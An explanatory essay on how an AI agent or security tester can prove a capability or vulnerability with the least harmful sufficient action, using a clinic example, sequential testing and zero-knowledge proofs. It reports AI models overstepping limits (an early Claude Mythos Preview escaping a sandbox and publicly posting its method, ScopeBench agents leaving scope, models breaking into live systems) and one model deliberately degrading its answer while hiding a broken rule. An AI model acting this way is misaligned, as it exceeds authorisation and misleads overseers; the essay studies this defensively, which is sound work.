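# Minimal sufficient action: how an AI agent can prove a capability without fully using it

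## Showing that harm is possible without causing it

People who run computer systems sometimes need proof that a harm is possible, such as an intruder reading private files or an AI model escaping the environment built to contain it. They may ask an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, to produce that proof. The agent has to do enough to convince someone but stop before it causes the harm. A minimal sufficient action is the least harmful authorised action that is still convincing enough.

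The system card (a safety report) for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, describes an agent that did more than was needed to prove a capability. In a behavioural test, a simulated user gave an early version of the model a "sandbox", a secured computer that should have been able to reach only a few chosen online services. The user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model found a route to the wider internet and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites, which Anthropic called a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

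The instruction covered the escape and the message. The message was also enough, because an unexpected email from a machine with almost no outside access was good evidence that the restriction had failed, and the researcher could have asked for the details in private. The public posts added nothing the researcher needed, and they exposed the method to anyone who came across them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, likewise counts only the posting as the incident, not the escape or the email.

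It is less clear whether the model needed broad internet access to send one message. If a narrower route existed, part of the escape was also unnecessary. The email also proved less than the word "escape" suggests. Anthropic pointed out that the sandbox was separate from the system running the model, and that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any internal company system.

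Anthropic was fairly confident that in incidents like this one, the model was trying to complete an assigned task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, are more worried about the model overall, but they too count the publicity among actions taken in pursuit of a user's objective. So an agent can go too far without wanting to do harm. The severe incidents that Anthropic reported all involved early versions of the model, though the final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

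### Basic terms

A demonstration is an action an agent takes so that someone else can conclude that a capability or a weakness exists. The claim is the exact statement the demonstration is meant to establish, and the verifier is the person or program that decides whether the demonstration succeeds. In the sandbox test, the verifier was the researcher. A demonstration is sufficient if it meets a standard of proof fixed beforehand. The standard is fixed beforehand because an agent that sets it along the way can justify almost any further step as more proof. An excess action is one the agent could leave out and still prove the claim to the agreed standard.

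Other terms come from security testing. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses definitions from the US standards institute NIST that include weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is a limited exploit made to show that the vulnerability is real. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players win by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. A marker is a harmless random string that testers plant so that reading or writing it proves access. Scope means the systems, people and kinds of action the agent is authorised to touch or use.

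### Refusal, underperformance and full use

An agent that refuses a dangerous task causes no harm, but its refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Before Anthropic allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview, testers pressed an early snapshot of the model to help steal model weights and cryptographic keys. The snapshot refused, which was reassuring about its willingness to help but didn't show whether it was able to.

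Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to tell apart from restraint, since in both cases the agent does less than it could. The difference is that a sandbagging agent lets the verifier mistake a poor result for its real limit, while an agent giving an honest minimal demonstration proves the claim and reports where it stopped. In another Mythos Preview incident, an early version of the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and did not report this. It tried to work out an answer independently, and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. It was hiding a broken rule more than an ability, but its answer would have misled anyone reading it about what the model knew.

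A worked safety argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) acknowledges that if a model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its capability carries an error that nobody can measure. The argument therefore relies on controls that work however capable the model is. The error is usually an underestimate, though, because an agent can hide an ability it has but cannot pass a well-designed test of an ability it lacks. A successful demonstration is therefore informative even when the verifier distrusts the agent, and much more informative than a failed one.

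Full use means carrying an exploit through to the harm it makes possible. This usually proves the claim beyond doubt, but it also causes the harm the system's owner wanted to avoid.

### An example: the clinic

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has 10,000 patients who log in to a website to see their medical records. The clinic asks an agent to show whether a logged-in patient can read another patient's record.

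Security specialists call this type of weakness an insecure direct object reference. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, part of a widely used guide to testing web applications, describes it as an application giving direct access to records or files based on user input. In CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), US and Australian security agencies warn that attackers can use such weaknesses to read, change or delete other people's data. These attacks work because the site does not properly check who is making a request and what that person is allowed to access.

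The agent has four options. The harm figures are in arbitrary units, with one unit for each real record that the agent reads.

| Option | What the agent does | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | Infers the weakness from the version of the software | 0 |
| B | Uses one test account to read a marker planted in another | 0.1 |
| C | Reads one real patient's record | 1 |
| D | Downloads all the records | 10,000 |

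The 0.1 for option B allows for the small disturbance of putting test data into a working system. Besides sparing real patients, this option has a practical advantage that testers already recognize. The copy of OWASP's guide in Y-Security's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References* (2024) recommends at least two user accounts because the tester then doesn't have to guess the names of other people's records.

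The options also differ in how strongly they support the claim, and option A is the weakest. Options C and D differ in what they show about severity. Option C, reading one record, has a demonstrated severity of one record, but the potential severity, meaning the worst harm the weakness could plausibly allow, may be the exposure of all 10,000. Option D demonstrates that larger harm by causing it.

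### The problem stated formally

Let S be the set of plans that the agent is authorised to carry out, and let H(s) be the harm that plan s causes. The agent should choose the plan in S with the smallest expected harm, E[H(s)], subject to two conditions:

P(verifier accepts the claim, if it is true) ≥ 1 − β

P(verifier accepts the claim, if it is false) ≤ α

Both probabilities depend on the plan, because the plan determines what evidence the verifier sees. Expected harm is the average harm across the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. As in ordinary statistical testing, α is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and β is the highest acceptable chance of failing to accept a true one. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, for example, the verifier must accept a true claim at least nine times in ten and a false one at most once in a hundred.

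Each condition rules out a bad plan that the others would allow. Without the condition on true claims, the best plan would be to do nothing, since that harms and misleads nobody. Without the condition on false claims, an agent could write the same confident report whether or not the weakness existed, and a trusting verifier would accept it. Restricting the choice to S excludes plans that do little harm but that the owner has forbidden, such as borrowing an employee's password.

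The agent should cause as little harm as possible while providing enough evidence to prove the capability. Once a plan does both, there is no benefit in making the evidence stronger. By this standard, the Mythos Preview posts would have been unnecessary even if they had made the researcher slightly more certain.

Suppose the clinic authorises options A, B and C. If A meets both conditions, the agent should choose it. If A falls short but B meets them, the agent should choose B, because reading a real record would do ten times the harm for no useful gain. It should choose C only if A and B both fail.

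However, averages can hide rare disasters. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing every record has an expected harm of 1, the same as a plan that is certain to read a single record. An owner who considers the first plan much worse should exclude it from S or give mass exposure a higher harm figure.

### When no authorised plan is enough

Now suppose the clinic authorises only A and B, and neither meets the standard. The agent should report that the claim can't be proved within these limits. The weakness may or may not exist, and the agent still has no permission to use option C. The clinic can then decide whether to widen the scope, accept weaker evidence or leave the question unsettled.

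*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 web-security tasks in which an agent cannot reach the goal without exceeding its limits. One closely resembles the clinic case. The agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary user and has to check whether that account can read a restricted ticket. It may request the ticket directly, but it may not reassign the ticket to itself, which is the only method that works. An agent that makes the direct request, is refused and ends the session has done the job properly.

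Across eight models, the estimated share of runs that stayed within scope ranged from 34% to 87%. The model with the highest share completed only 12% of the tasks when no limits applied, so lack of skill may explain some of its good behaviour. The tasks also put agents under unusually strong pressure, because they offer no legitimate way to succeed.

In 46 runs, the agent obtained the flag by forbidden means and then did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had left the scope, then look for a permitted alternative until they ran out of turns. A program that checked only the final answer would have recorded these runs as ordinary failures. An answer of "not provable within these limits" is therefore trustworthy only if the verifier can see what the agent did as well as what it submitted.

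The agent also needs a working way to give that answer. Anthropic found that in one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into live systems, the model had first tried to abandon an impossible task, but a configuration error had prevented it from doing so.

### Proving too little and doing too much

A demonstration can fail by proving too little or by doing too much. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) argues that counting captured flags, the usual way to score security agents, is a poor guide to either failure in paid work. A captured flag proves that the attack worked, but a written report can describe a vulnerability the agent never proved, which can lead the client to repair something that was never broken. An agent that follows a link onto somebody else's system has crossed a legal line, and the client may not find out until they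 read the report.

Human testers can also do too much. In June 2024, researchers at the security company CertiK found that the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken could credit an account with a deposit that the user had not completed, and they used the bug to withdraw nearly $3 million. CoinDesk's *Kraken Says Hackers Turned to 'Extortion' After Exploiting Bug for $3M* (2024) reports that Kraken's reward program for finding bugs required researchers to exploit a bug only as far as necessary to prove it, and to return whatever they took. The Block's *Kraken discloses it was exploited for nearly $3 million* reports that Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, argued that a credit of $4 was sufficient proof.

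SC Media's *CertiK researchers accused of stealing $3M before reporting crypto bug* quotes CertiK's defence that the repeated large withdrawals were part of the test, and that Kraken should explain why its defences missed them. This has some merit, because a $4 test could not have shown whether the exchange would notice a large theft. But Kraken's reward rules covered only what was needed to prove the bug existed, which did not require testing whether Kraken would detect a theft. CertiK later returned the money, apart from a small amount lost to fees.

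An agent can exceed its limits and still fail to prove that harm is possible. In 285 of the 1,440 ScopeBench runs with limits, an automated judge found that the agent had crossed the boundary without recovering the flag that would have served as proof. The true number is probably lower, because an expert who rechecked 50 runs that the judge had marked as violations found that 14 were within scope.

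### Where the formulation comes from

"Minimal sufficient action", as formulated here, combines ideas from several fields and has no single literature under that name. Scope and the proof of concept come from security testing, and the two error rates come from statistics. Two more ideas come from AI safety research: impact measures, which are formulas for scoring how much an action changes the world, and mild optimisation, the study of agents that settle for a good enough result instead of pushing a goal to its extreme.

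The closest existing term in that research is probably the *Minimality principle*, set out in an entry on the forum LessWrong. It holds that the first sufficiently advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later AIs from destroying the world. Like minimal sufficient action, it fixes what the plan must achieve and then minimises the danger. But that danger comes mainly from the kinds of thinking the AI has to do, whereas the clinic is concerned with what the agent does to patients' records. The principle also has no verifier, because the plan works if it prevents the disaster, whether or not anyone has seen proof.

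## Deciding what must be proved and how surely

The minimum an agent must do depends on what it has to prove. "The clinic's website is insecure" could mean that the code contains a mistake, or that anyone who logs in can read all 10,000 records. Evidence that proves one of these claims may barely support the other.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | What it means at the clinic | What would show it |
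|---|---|---|
| The weakness exists | The site doesn't check who owns a record | Reading the code |
| An attacker can reach it | A patient's account can send requests to the faulty page | A response from that page |
| An attacker can use it | The page returns somebody else's record | One such record, real or planted |
| An attacker can use it reliably | The request works at some stated rate | Repeated attempts, counting the failures |
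| It affects many people | A large share of the 10,000 records is open | A count or a sample |

Successfully using a weakness also proves that it exists and that an attacker can reach it. It doesn't prove reliability or extent, which are separate. A weakness might work once in ten attempts and expose every patient, or work every time and expose one small branch of the clinic. A single success shows little about reliability if nobody counts the failures. An agent that makes 20 attempts with an exploit that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success.

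ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry showed first that they could get into a system, and then that they could see another person's data. In June 2025, they logged in to McHire, a recruitment system that most McDonald's franchisees use, by typing "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant, but its only staff were employees of Paradox.ai, the company behind McHire, so they had "still not demonstrated any actual confidentiality or integrity impact". They then looked at a test application of their own, which had a record number of about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, they got another applicant's contact details.

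That one record proved that an attacker could use the weakness. The researchers judged its extent from the record number and reported that the personal data of more than 64 million applicants was exposed. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes this, stating that most of the records were chats that were not tied to any candidate and held no personal information. The researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details, so an estimate from that small sample would also have been too high. Paradox had an interest in a low number, but it was also the only party that could count the records without opening strangers' files.

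### Why "prove the impact" is a poor instruction

An instruction to "prove the impact" leaves the agent to choose which of these claims to establish, because "impact" could mean one stolen record or the loss of the whole database. Human testers get similar instructions. Under the bug bounty rules of Consensys, a blockchain software company, testers are asked to submit one vulnerability per report unless they have to combine several "to provide impact", a phrase with no obvious upper limit.

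The dispute between CertiK and Kraken was partly about what the testers needed to prove. According to a CertiK statement that Coinlive reposted, they wanted to find out whether an attacker could fake a deposit, whether the attacker could withdraw the faked money, and which controls a large withdrawal would trigger. The $4 credit that Kraken's security chief considered sufficient showed that a deposit could be faked, but not that the money could be withdrawn. Withdrawing a few dollars would probably have shown that too.

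The question about controls has no natural end, because as long as no alarm goes off, there is always a larger withdrawal to try. In a later set of answers, also carried by Coinlive, CertiK said that after all its withdrawals it still had not found the upper limit of Kraken's protection. CertiK afterwards admitted "errors in judgment" without specifying them.

A better question would have been whether a single withdrawal of $10,000 raises an alert within an hour. One attempt would have answered it, and Kraken could have refused permission before any money moved. The clinic's claim should be just as specific: "A person logged in as an ordinary patient can read at least one record belonging to someone else." The agent then knows it has finished once it reads one such record.

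### How strong the evidence has to be

Once the claim is fixed, the clinic has to decide how sure it wants to be. Suppose it gives the claim a probability of 0.2 before any testing (the prior) and will accept the claim once that probability reaches 0.99 (the threshold).

The calculation is easier in odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A threshold of 0.99 gives odds of 99. Evidence moves the odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

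odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The clinic therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 99/0.25, or 396. The ratios below are assumptions, like the harm figures.

| Option | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: infer from the software version | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: read a marker in a test account | 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.1 |
| C: read one real record | 1,000 | 0.996 | 1 |
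| D: download all the records | 2,000 | 0.998 | 10,000 |

Option A has a low ratio because many sites run the same version safely. Options B and C have the same ratio because the site makes the same mistake in both, and whether the record belongs to a real patient doesn't affect the proof. Neither is conclusive, because the tester might, for instance, still be logged in to the second account without noticing. Option D removes a little of the remaining doubt but does 100,000 times as much harm as option B.

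Meeting a threshold of 0.99 can require an error rate well below 1%. Suppose a test accepts a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90, which raises the clinic's probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to only 0.957. For the clinic to reach 0.99, the test must accept a false claim at most about once in 440 times.

The threshold should depend on what the clinic will do with the answer. In the abstract of Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the investigator decides which risks of a wrong decision are acceptable. If the only harms to consider are those of the two possible mistakes, a threshold of 0.99 makes sense when accepting a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That threshold might be right for telling 10,000 patients that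 their records were exposed, but it is far too strict for asking a programmer to spend an hour on the code. Option A's 0.50 is enough for that request, and the programmer may then settle the question without the agent accessing any records.

### Showing extent without downloading everything

The likelihood ratios above apply only to the claim that a patient can read at least one other person's record. Option B proves that the weakness can be exploited, but it is weak evidence about how many records are open. If all of them are open, the agent will almost certainly be able to read a marker placed in a random part of the system. If only half are open, it has an even chance. Reading the marker therefore favors the first possibility over the second by a likelihood ratio of about 2.

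The clinic could spread ten test patients at random across its branches and types of record. If only half the records were open, the agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reading all ten markers. Ten successes would therefore be strong evidence that more than half are open, and the test would do about 1 unit of harm instead of 10,000. It would not show that every record is open, because with 90% of records open the agent would still read all ten markers about a third of the time. Proving that most records are open thus does much less harm than proving that all of them are, and for most decisions it is just as useful.

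Sampling works only if the test patients resemble the real ones. Test accounts created last week might all sit on a new server that lacks the check, while older records are safe. Reading the code avoids this problem. If one faulty function handles every request, a programmer can see that the fault applies to every record, and the clinic can count its own patients to learn how many are affected.

### Testing reliability one attempt at a time

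Proving a claim about reliability takes repeated attempts, and each one may do some harm. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps the number of attempts low. An ordinary test fixes that number in advance, but with Wald's test the evaluator checks the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as there is enough to accept or reject the claim.

Suppose the clinic's website runs on several servers and only some of them lack the check, so the same request works on some attempts and fails on others. The clinic wants to know whether it works 50% of the time or 10% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The method, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* sets it out, runs as follows:

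1. Set two limits from the error rates. The upper limit is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The lower limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526.
2. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. After a success, multiply the ratio by 0.5/0.1, or 5. After a failure, multiply it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.
4. If the ratio is 19 or more, stop and conclude that the rate is 50%. If it is 0.0526 or less, stop and conclude that it is 10%. Otherwise, make another attempt.

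Two successes in a row give a ratio of 25, so the agent stops after two attempts. Failures count for less, because an exploit that works half the time also fails half the time. Five failures in a row bring the ratio to 0.0529, just short of the limit, and a sixth ends the test. After one failure and two successes the ratio is about 13.9, so the agent has to keep testing.

The encyclopedia's formula for the average length of the test gives about five attempts if the true rate is 50% and about seven if it is 10%. These figures are somewhat low because the formula assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a limit, but a success multiplies the ratio by five and can take it past the limit. Working through the possible sequences gives averages of about 6.5 and 8.6 attempts, with true error rates nearer 3% than 5%. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 13 to keep both error rates within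 5%.

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that this test needs the fewest attempts on average of all tests with error rates no higher than its own, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. If every attempt does the same harm, it also does the least harm on average.

The proof doesn't cover true rates between 10% and 50%, such as 25%. At such a rate, the test can take longer on average than a fixed-length test, and it still ends by choosing 50% or 10%. An unlucky run can also be long whatever the true rate, so the clinic should set a maximum number of attempts. If the maximum is 20 and the true rate is 50% or 10%, the agent would have to report "undecided" about one time in fifty.

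Calculating the ratio also assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. An agent that improves its method after each failure breaks that assumption. It should settle on a method before it starts counting attempts, and report the earlier ones separately.

### Who sets the threshold

The clinic should set the threshold, since it has to act on the answer. The agent shouldn't set it, and a verifier who sets it as the evidence comes in may ask for too much.

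One reason is scepticism. Kraken's *Bug Bounty Program Overview* lists 434 reports in a year, of which the company rewarded 26, or about 6%. A verifier who used 6% as the prior would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,550 to reach 0.99. Option B would reach only 0.985, while option D would pass with 0.992. In fact, 6% is too low a prior, because Kraken also refuses to pay for duplicates and known problems. Still, the example shows how a sceptical verifier's low prior can make a mass download look necessary.

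The clinic can give such a verifier better evidence by combining options A and B. Likelihood ratios multiply when two pieces of evidence are unlikely to mislead for the same reason. The software version and the marker meet this condition, since a mix-up between test accounts doesn't affect which version the site runs. Together they have a ratio of 4,000, twice that of option D, with a harm of 0.1. Repeating option B would help less, because a tester who was logged in to the wrong account the first time may well be logged in to it again.

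An agent that is sure of the weakness and a manager who doubts it can both be tempted to run another round of tests, each hoping to persuade the other. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start from different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own view.

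A verifier may also ask for more evidence because someone else bears the cost. In Wald's setting, one person pays for the evidence and decides when there is enough. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits these roles in a mathematical model, with drug approval as its main example. A company pays for trials and gains from approval whether or not the drug is good, while a regulator decides whether to approve it. If the regulator can always ask for more evidence, it demands stronger evidence than it needs to be willing to approve the drug, and the company gives up sooner on drugs that look doubtful. Both do better if the regulator commits to a standard before the research starts, and it then chooses a lower one.

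This problem is worse at the clinic. The company in the model eventually stops running trials because they cost it money. When an agent opens another medical record, the patient bears the harm, so neither the agent nor the verifier has the same reason to stop.

Henry and Ottaviani also found that when research is costly enough, society does best if the company can make only one request, which the regulator must accept or reject without asking for more evidence. The company then stops its research as soon as it has just enough evidence for the regulator to approve. When research is cheap, this arrangement lets too many bad drugs through. Using medical records as evidence is comparable to doing costly research, which favours having the agent submit one report that the clinic judges as it stands.

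The verifier also has to know which evidence was off limits. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts studied cases in which an interested party can hide evidence but can't fake it. They concluded that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need a rival party to bring out the facts, because it can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. This is usually sensible, but it counts against an agent that could have read a real record and held back. If the verifier knows that the clinic had forbidden option C, they can't infer from the missing record whether the weakness exists.

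### When the standard moves during the task

Suppose the clinic accepts 0.99 at the start, sees the result of option B, and then asks for 0.999. The required likelihood ratio rises from 396 to 3,996. Option D alone no longer meets the standard, despite the harm it causes, but options A and B together just meet it. The agent should report that it met the original standard and treat the higher one as a new request that needs separate authorisation.

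Raising the standard in steps can also lead people to accept something they would have refused as a whole. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) models an employer who knows how hard a task is and a worker who doesn't. The employer's best policy is to let the worker believe that the task is probably easy, and to reveal that it is hard only when he is close to finishing. The worker then completes a job he would not have started had he known how hard it was. An AI agent may not weigh effort as that worker does, but the clinic's managers could be influenced in a similar way. After approving one real record, then ten, they may approve a thousand more readily than if they had been asked for a thousand at the start.

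Lowering the standard midway causes a different error. In the reliability test, a success on the first attempt gives a ratio of 5. If the agent then decided that 5 was enough, it would wrongly report a 50% success rate at least 10% of the time when the true rate was 10%. That is at least twice the error the clinic had agreed to. If the agent keeps the limit at 20, it can check the ratio after every attempt, because when the true rate is 10%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many attempts it makes.

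## Finding evidence that harms no one

In the clinic example, reading a marker in a test account supports the claim as strongly as reading a patient's record but does a tenth of the harm. Testers have several other substitutes for full use, which differ in what they prove and how they can mislead a verifier.

### Markers and test accounts

To test whether an agent can read protected data, the verifier puts a marker where only an intruder could see it and asks the agent to return it. To test whether the agent can write, the verifier gives the agent a new marker and later checks whether that marker is in the protected place.

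A 128-bit marker is one of 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) equally likely strings. An agent that made a billion guesses a second for a century would have roughly a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding it. The verifier can therefore ignore guessing, provided the marker comes from a good random generator.

The remaining doubt is that the marker reached the agent by another route. Someone may have left it in a log file, in the agent's instructions or in the script that set up the test. If the weakness is real, a competent agent will almost always return the marker, so the likelihood ratio is roughly:

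1 / (chance of a correct guess + chance of a leak)

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, the ratio is 1,000, as assumed for option B. A longer string wouldn't raise it, but halving the chance of a leak would double it. The verifier can reduce that chance by generating the marker just before the test, storing it in only one place and recording the agent's requests. The verifier can also plant a second marker where the claimed weakness doesn't reach. If the agent returns that one too, either there has been a leak or the agent has found a different weakness.

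Test accounts let the tester act as both the intruder and the victim. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* recommends that testers use only accounts they own or have the holder's explicit permission to use. As with sampling, the result can mislead if test accounts differ from real ones, for example because the clinic's programmers have exempted them from the ownership check for convenience.

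### Harmless payloads

A payload is the part of an exploit that acts once the exploit has worked. Testers can replace a damaging payload with a harmless one, such as a command that prints the computer's name instead of one that deletes its files. If the name comes back, the tester has shown that an intruder can run a command on that machine. At the clinic, an agent could change a comment in a test patient's file to show that one patient can alter another's record, leaving real prescriptions alone. Kraken's $4 credit worked similarly, since it was the same false deposit in a trivial amount.

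A harmless command may work even if a damaging one would not. Printing a computer's name takes few permissions, while deleting patient files may take permissions that the intruder doesn't have. Security software may also ignore the first command and block the second. The harmless action is better evidence if it needs the same permissions as the harmful one.

Delivering a harmless payload can still cause harm. Some exploits work by corrupting a program's memory, which can crash the program before the payload runs. On the clinic's live server, a crash could take the records offline when a doctor needs them.

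### Crashes on a private copy

If anyone can install the software, the agent can run its own copy and look for an input that makes it crash. A crash that the agent can reproduce proves that this version has a bug that the input triggers. It doesn't prove that an attacker would gain anything, because many bugs only stop the program. CERT/CC therefore advises against submitting unanalysed crash data without explaining why it is a security weakness. Results from the copy can also be misleading if the agent installed it with unusual settings or sent the input straight to a component that the live site shields from outsiders.

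Tests on private copies can still be enough to prove that a flaw is real. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in software that secures billions of dollars on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The researchers worked only on local copies with invented inputs and reported the flaws privately. The maintainers could check each report against their own code, so they didn't need a demonstration on a live system. They confirmed and fixed all 14 flaws.

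### Attacks on a simulated copy of a live system

A tester can also copy the live system's data and current state and carry out the whole attack on the copy. Blockchains suit this method because their contents are public. Many run smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money automatically, and anyone can copy a contract's code and balances to a private computer.

In a project that Anthropic published in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts on copies of a blockchain. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they copied the blockchain as it stood at a chosen point and gave an agent the contract's source code, software tools and 60 minutes to write a working exploit. A program then ran the exploit on the copy and counted it as a success if the agent's balance rose by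 at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. This minimum stopped agents from passing by making tiny trading profits.

The researchers also tested models on contracts that were attacked only after the models' training data ended, because a model might have read about the older attacks. Finally, they ran two models on recently launched contracts with no known weaknesses.

| Contracts | Exploited by at least one model | Simulated takings |
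|---|---|---|
| All 405 | 207 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| Those attacked after the training data ended | 19 (56%) | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known weakness | 2 | $3,694 |

In the first test, ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money in the second row, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical contract would yield. In the third test, running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on every contract cost a total of $3,476. After that cost, the two successful exploits made an average profit of $109.

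In the simulation, agents could take actions that would have been excessive on a live blockchain. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining many more of the places with the same weakness. A gain of 0.1 units was enough to prove that the weakness could be exploited. Taking more showed how much a thief could steal, and because the agents worked on a private copy, no one lost money.

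The results are weaker evidence about what would happen on the live blockchain. Each agent started with a million units of currency, which many attackers would have to borrow. The copy had no rival traders and no owners who might notice the theft and intervene. The amount at stake also depended on the date of the copy. One newly found weakness was worth about $2,500 in the simulation but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held the most money.

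Four days after the agent found the other new weakness, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues had found no way to contact the developer. Their test harmed nobody, but it couldn't protect the contract's users because the proof never reached anyone who could fix the fault.

The clinic can't copy its system so freely, because an exact copy would contain all 10,000 real records, and an agent that downloaded them from the copy would still have them. The clinic would need to fill the copy with invented records instead. The agent could then carry out option D without harm, though the result would apply to the real site only as far as the two systems matched.

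### Zero-knowledge proofs from the ground up

With all these substitutes, the verifier usually learns how the attack works, which can be dangerous. zkoranges notes in *zkPoEX*, a software tool for proving exploits, that exploit code sent to the people responsible for a smart contract can leak through a hacked inbox or an insider before they fix the fault. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the verifier that an exploit exists without revealing it.

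A standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The verifier is colour-blind and suspects they are the same, and the prover wants to show that they differ without revealing which is which.

1. The verifier holds one ball in each hand and shows them to the prover.
2. The verifier puts both hands behind their back and flips a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
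3. The verifier shows the balls again, and the prover says whether they have changed places.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

If the balls differ, the prover is right every time. If they are identical, the prover has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, list the three properties that a secure proof of this kind must have:

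- **Completeness:** an honest prover always convinces the verifier. In the terms used for the clinic, β is zero.
- **Soundness:** a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of something false. This chance is α, and each extra round with the balls halves it.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The ball example shows how the third property can be checked. The verifier knows when they swapped the balls, so they could have written out the 20 correct answers without the prover. The answers therefore can't contain any new information about the colours. They convince the verifier because the prover gave them without seeing the swaps.

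A recording of the game wouldn't convince anyone else, because the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Many modern systems replace the coin flips with the output of a hash function, a calculation that scrambles data unpredictably. The prover can then produce a single file that anyone can check.

Computer proofs usually concern a statement of the form "I know a secret w for which C(x, w) = 0", where x is public information and C is a set of equations, called a circuit, that w must satisfy. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and that the total was 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

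### Turning a software flaw into a provable statement

To prove an exploit this way, the prover needs a circuit that accepts the secret only if the exploit works. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) set out this approach. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, built a tool that produces such statements from ordinary software. In outline, "I know an input that triggers this flaw" becomes provable as follows:

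1. The prover and the verifier agree on the program, the rule that the flaw breaks and a maximum number of steps for the run.
2. The tool translates the program into equations that only a genuine run can satisfy. Each step must follow from the one before, and each reading of the memory must return what the program last stored there.
3. Further equations require the run to break the rule, for example by writing outside the memory set aside for the data.
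4. The prover runs the program privately on the secret input. The record of that run is w, and the prover shows that it satisfies all the equations.

The verifier can then conclude that the prover knows an input that makes this version of the program break this rule within the agreed number of steps.

Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on known flaws in old versions of three programs: GRIT, which converts images; FFmpeg, which processes video and sound; and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. A server can leak data this way without crashing or behaving oddly, so there may be no obvious error to prove. The tool therefore labels stored data by who may see it, and the proof shows that protected data reached an outsider.

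The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Every step of the run adds equations, and Trail of Bits noted in 2020 that the prover's work usually grows at least in proportion to the size of the circuit. A flaw that appears after a million steps takes much more computation to prove than one that appears after a thousand. *Cheesecloth* reduces the work by calculating in advance whatever depends only on public information. It reduces the work further by revealing some information about which parts of the code ran, but this gives readers hints about where to look for the flaw.

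Cheesecloth covers programs written in C, C++ and Rust. *Introducing Cheesecloth*, by its developer Galois, lists memory errors, information leaks and some cryptographic bugs among the flaws the tool can handle. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a prover can also work from the compiled program, without its source code. An outside tester could therefore prove that commercial software has a flaw even when the owner keeps the source code secret.

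### Proofs about blockchain programs

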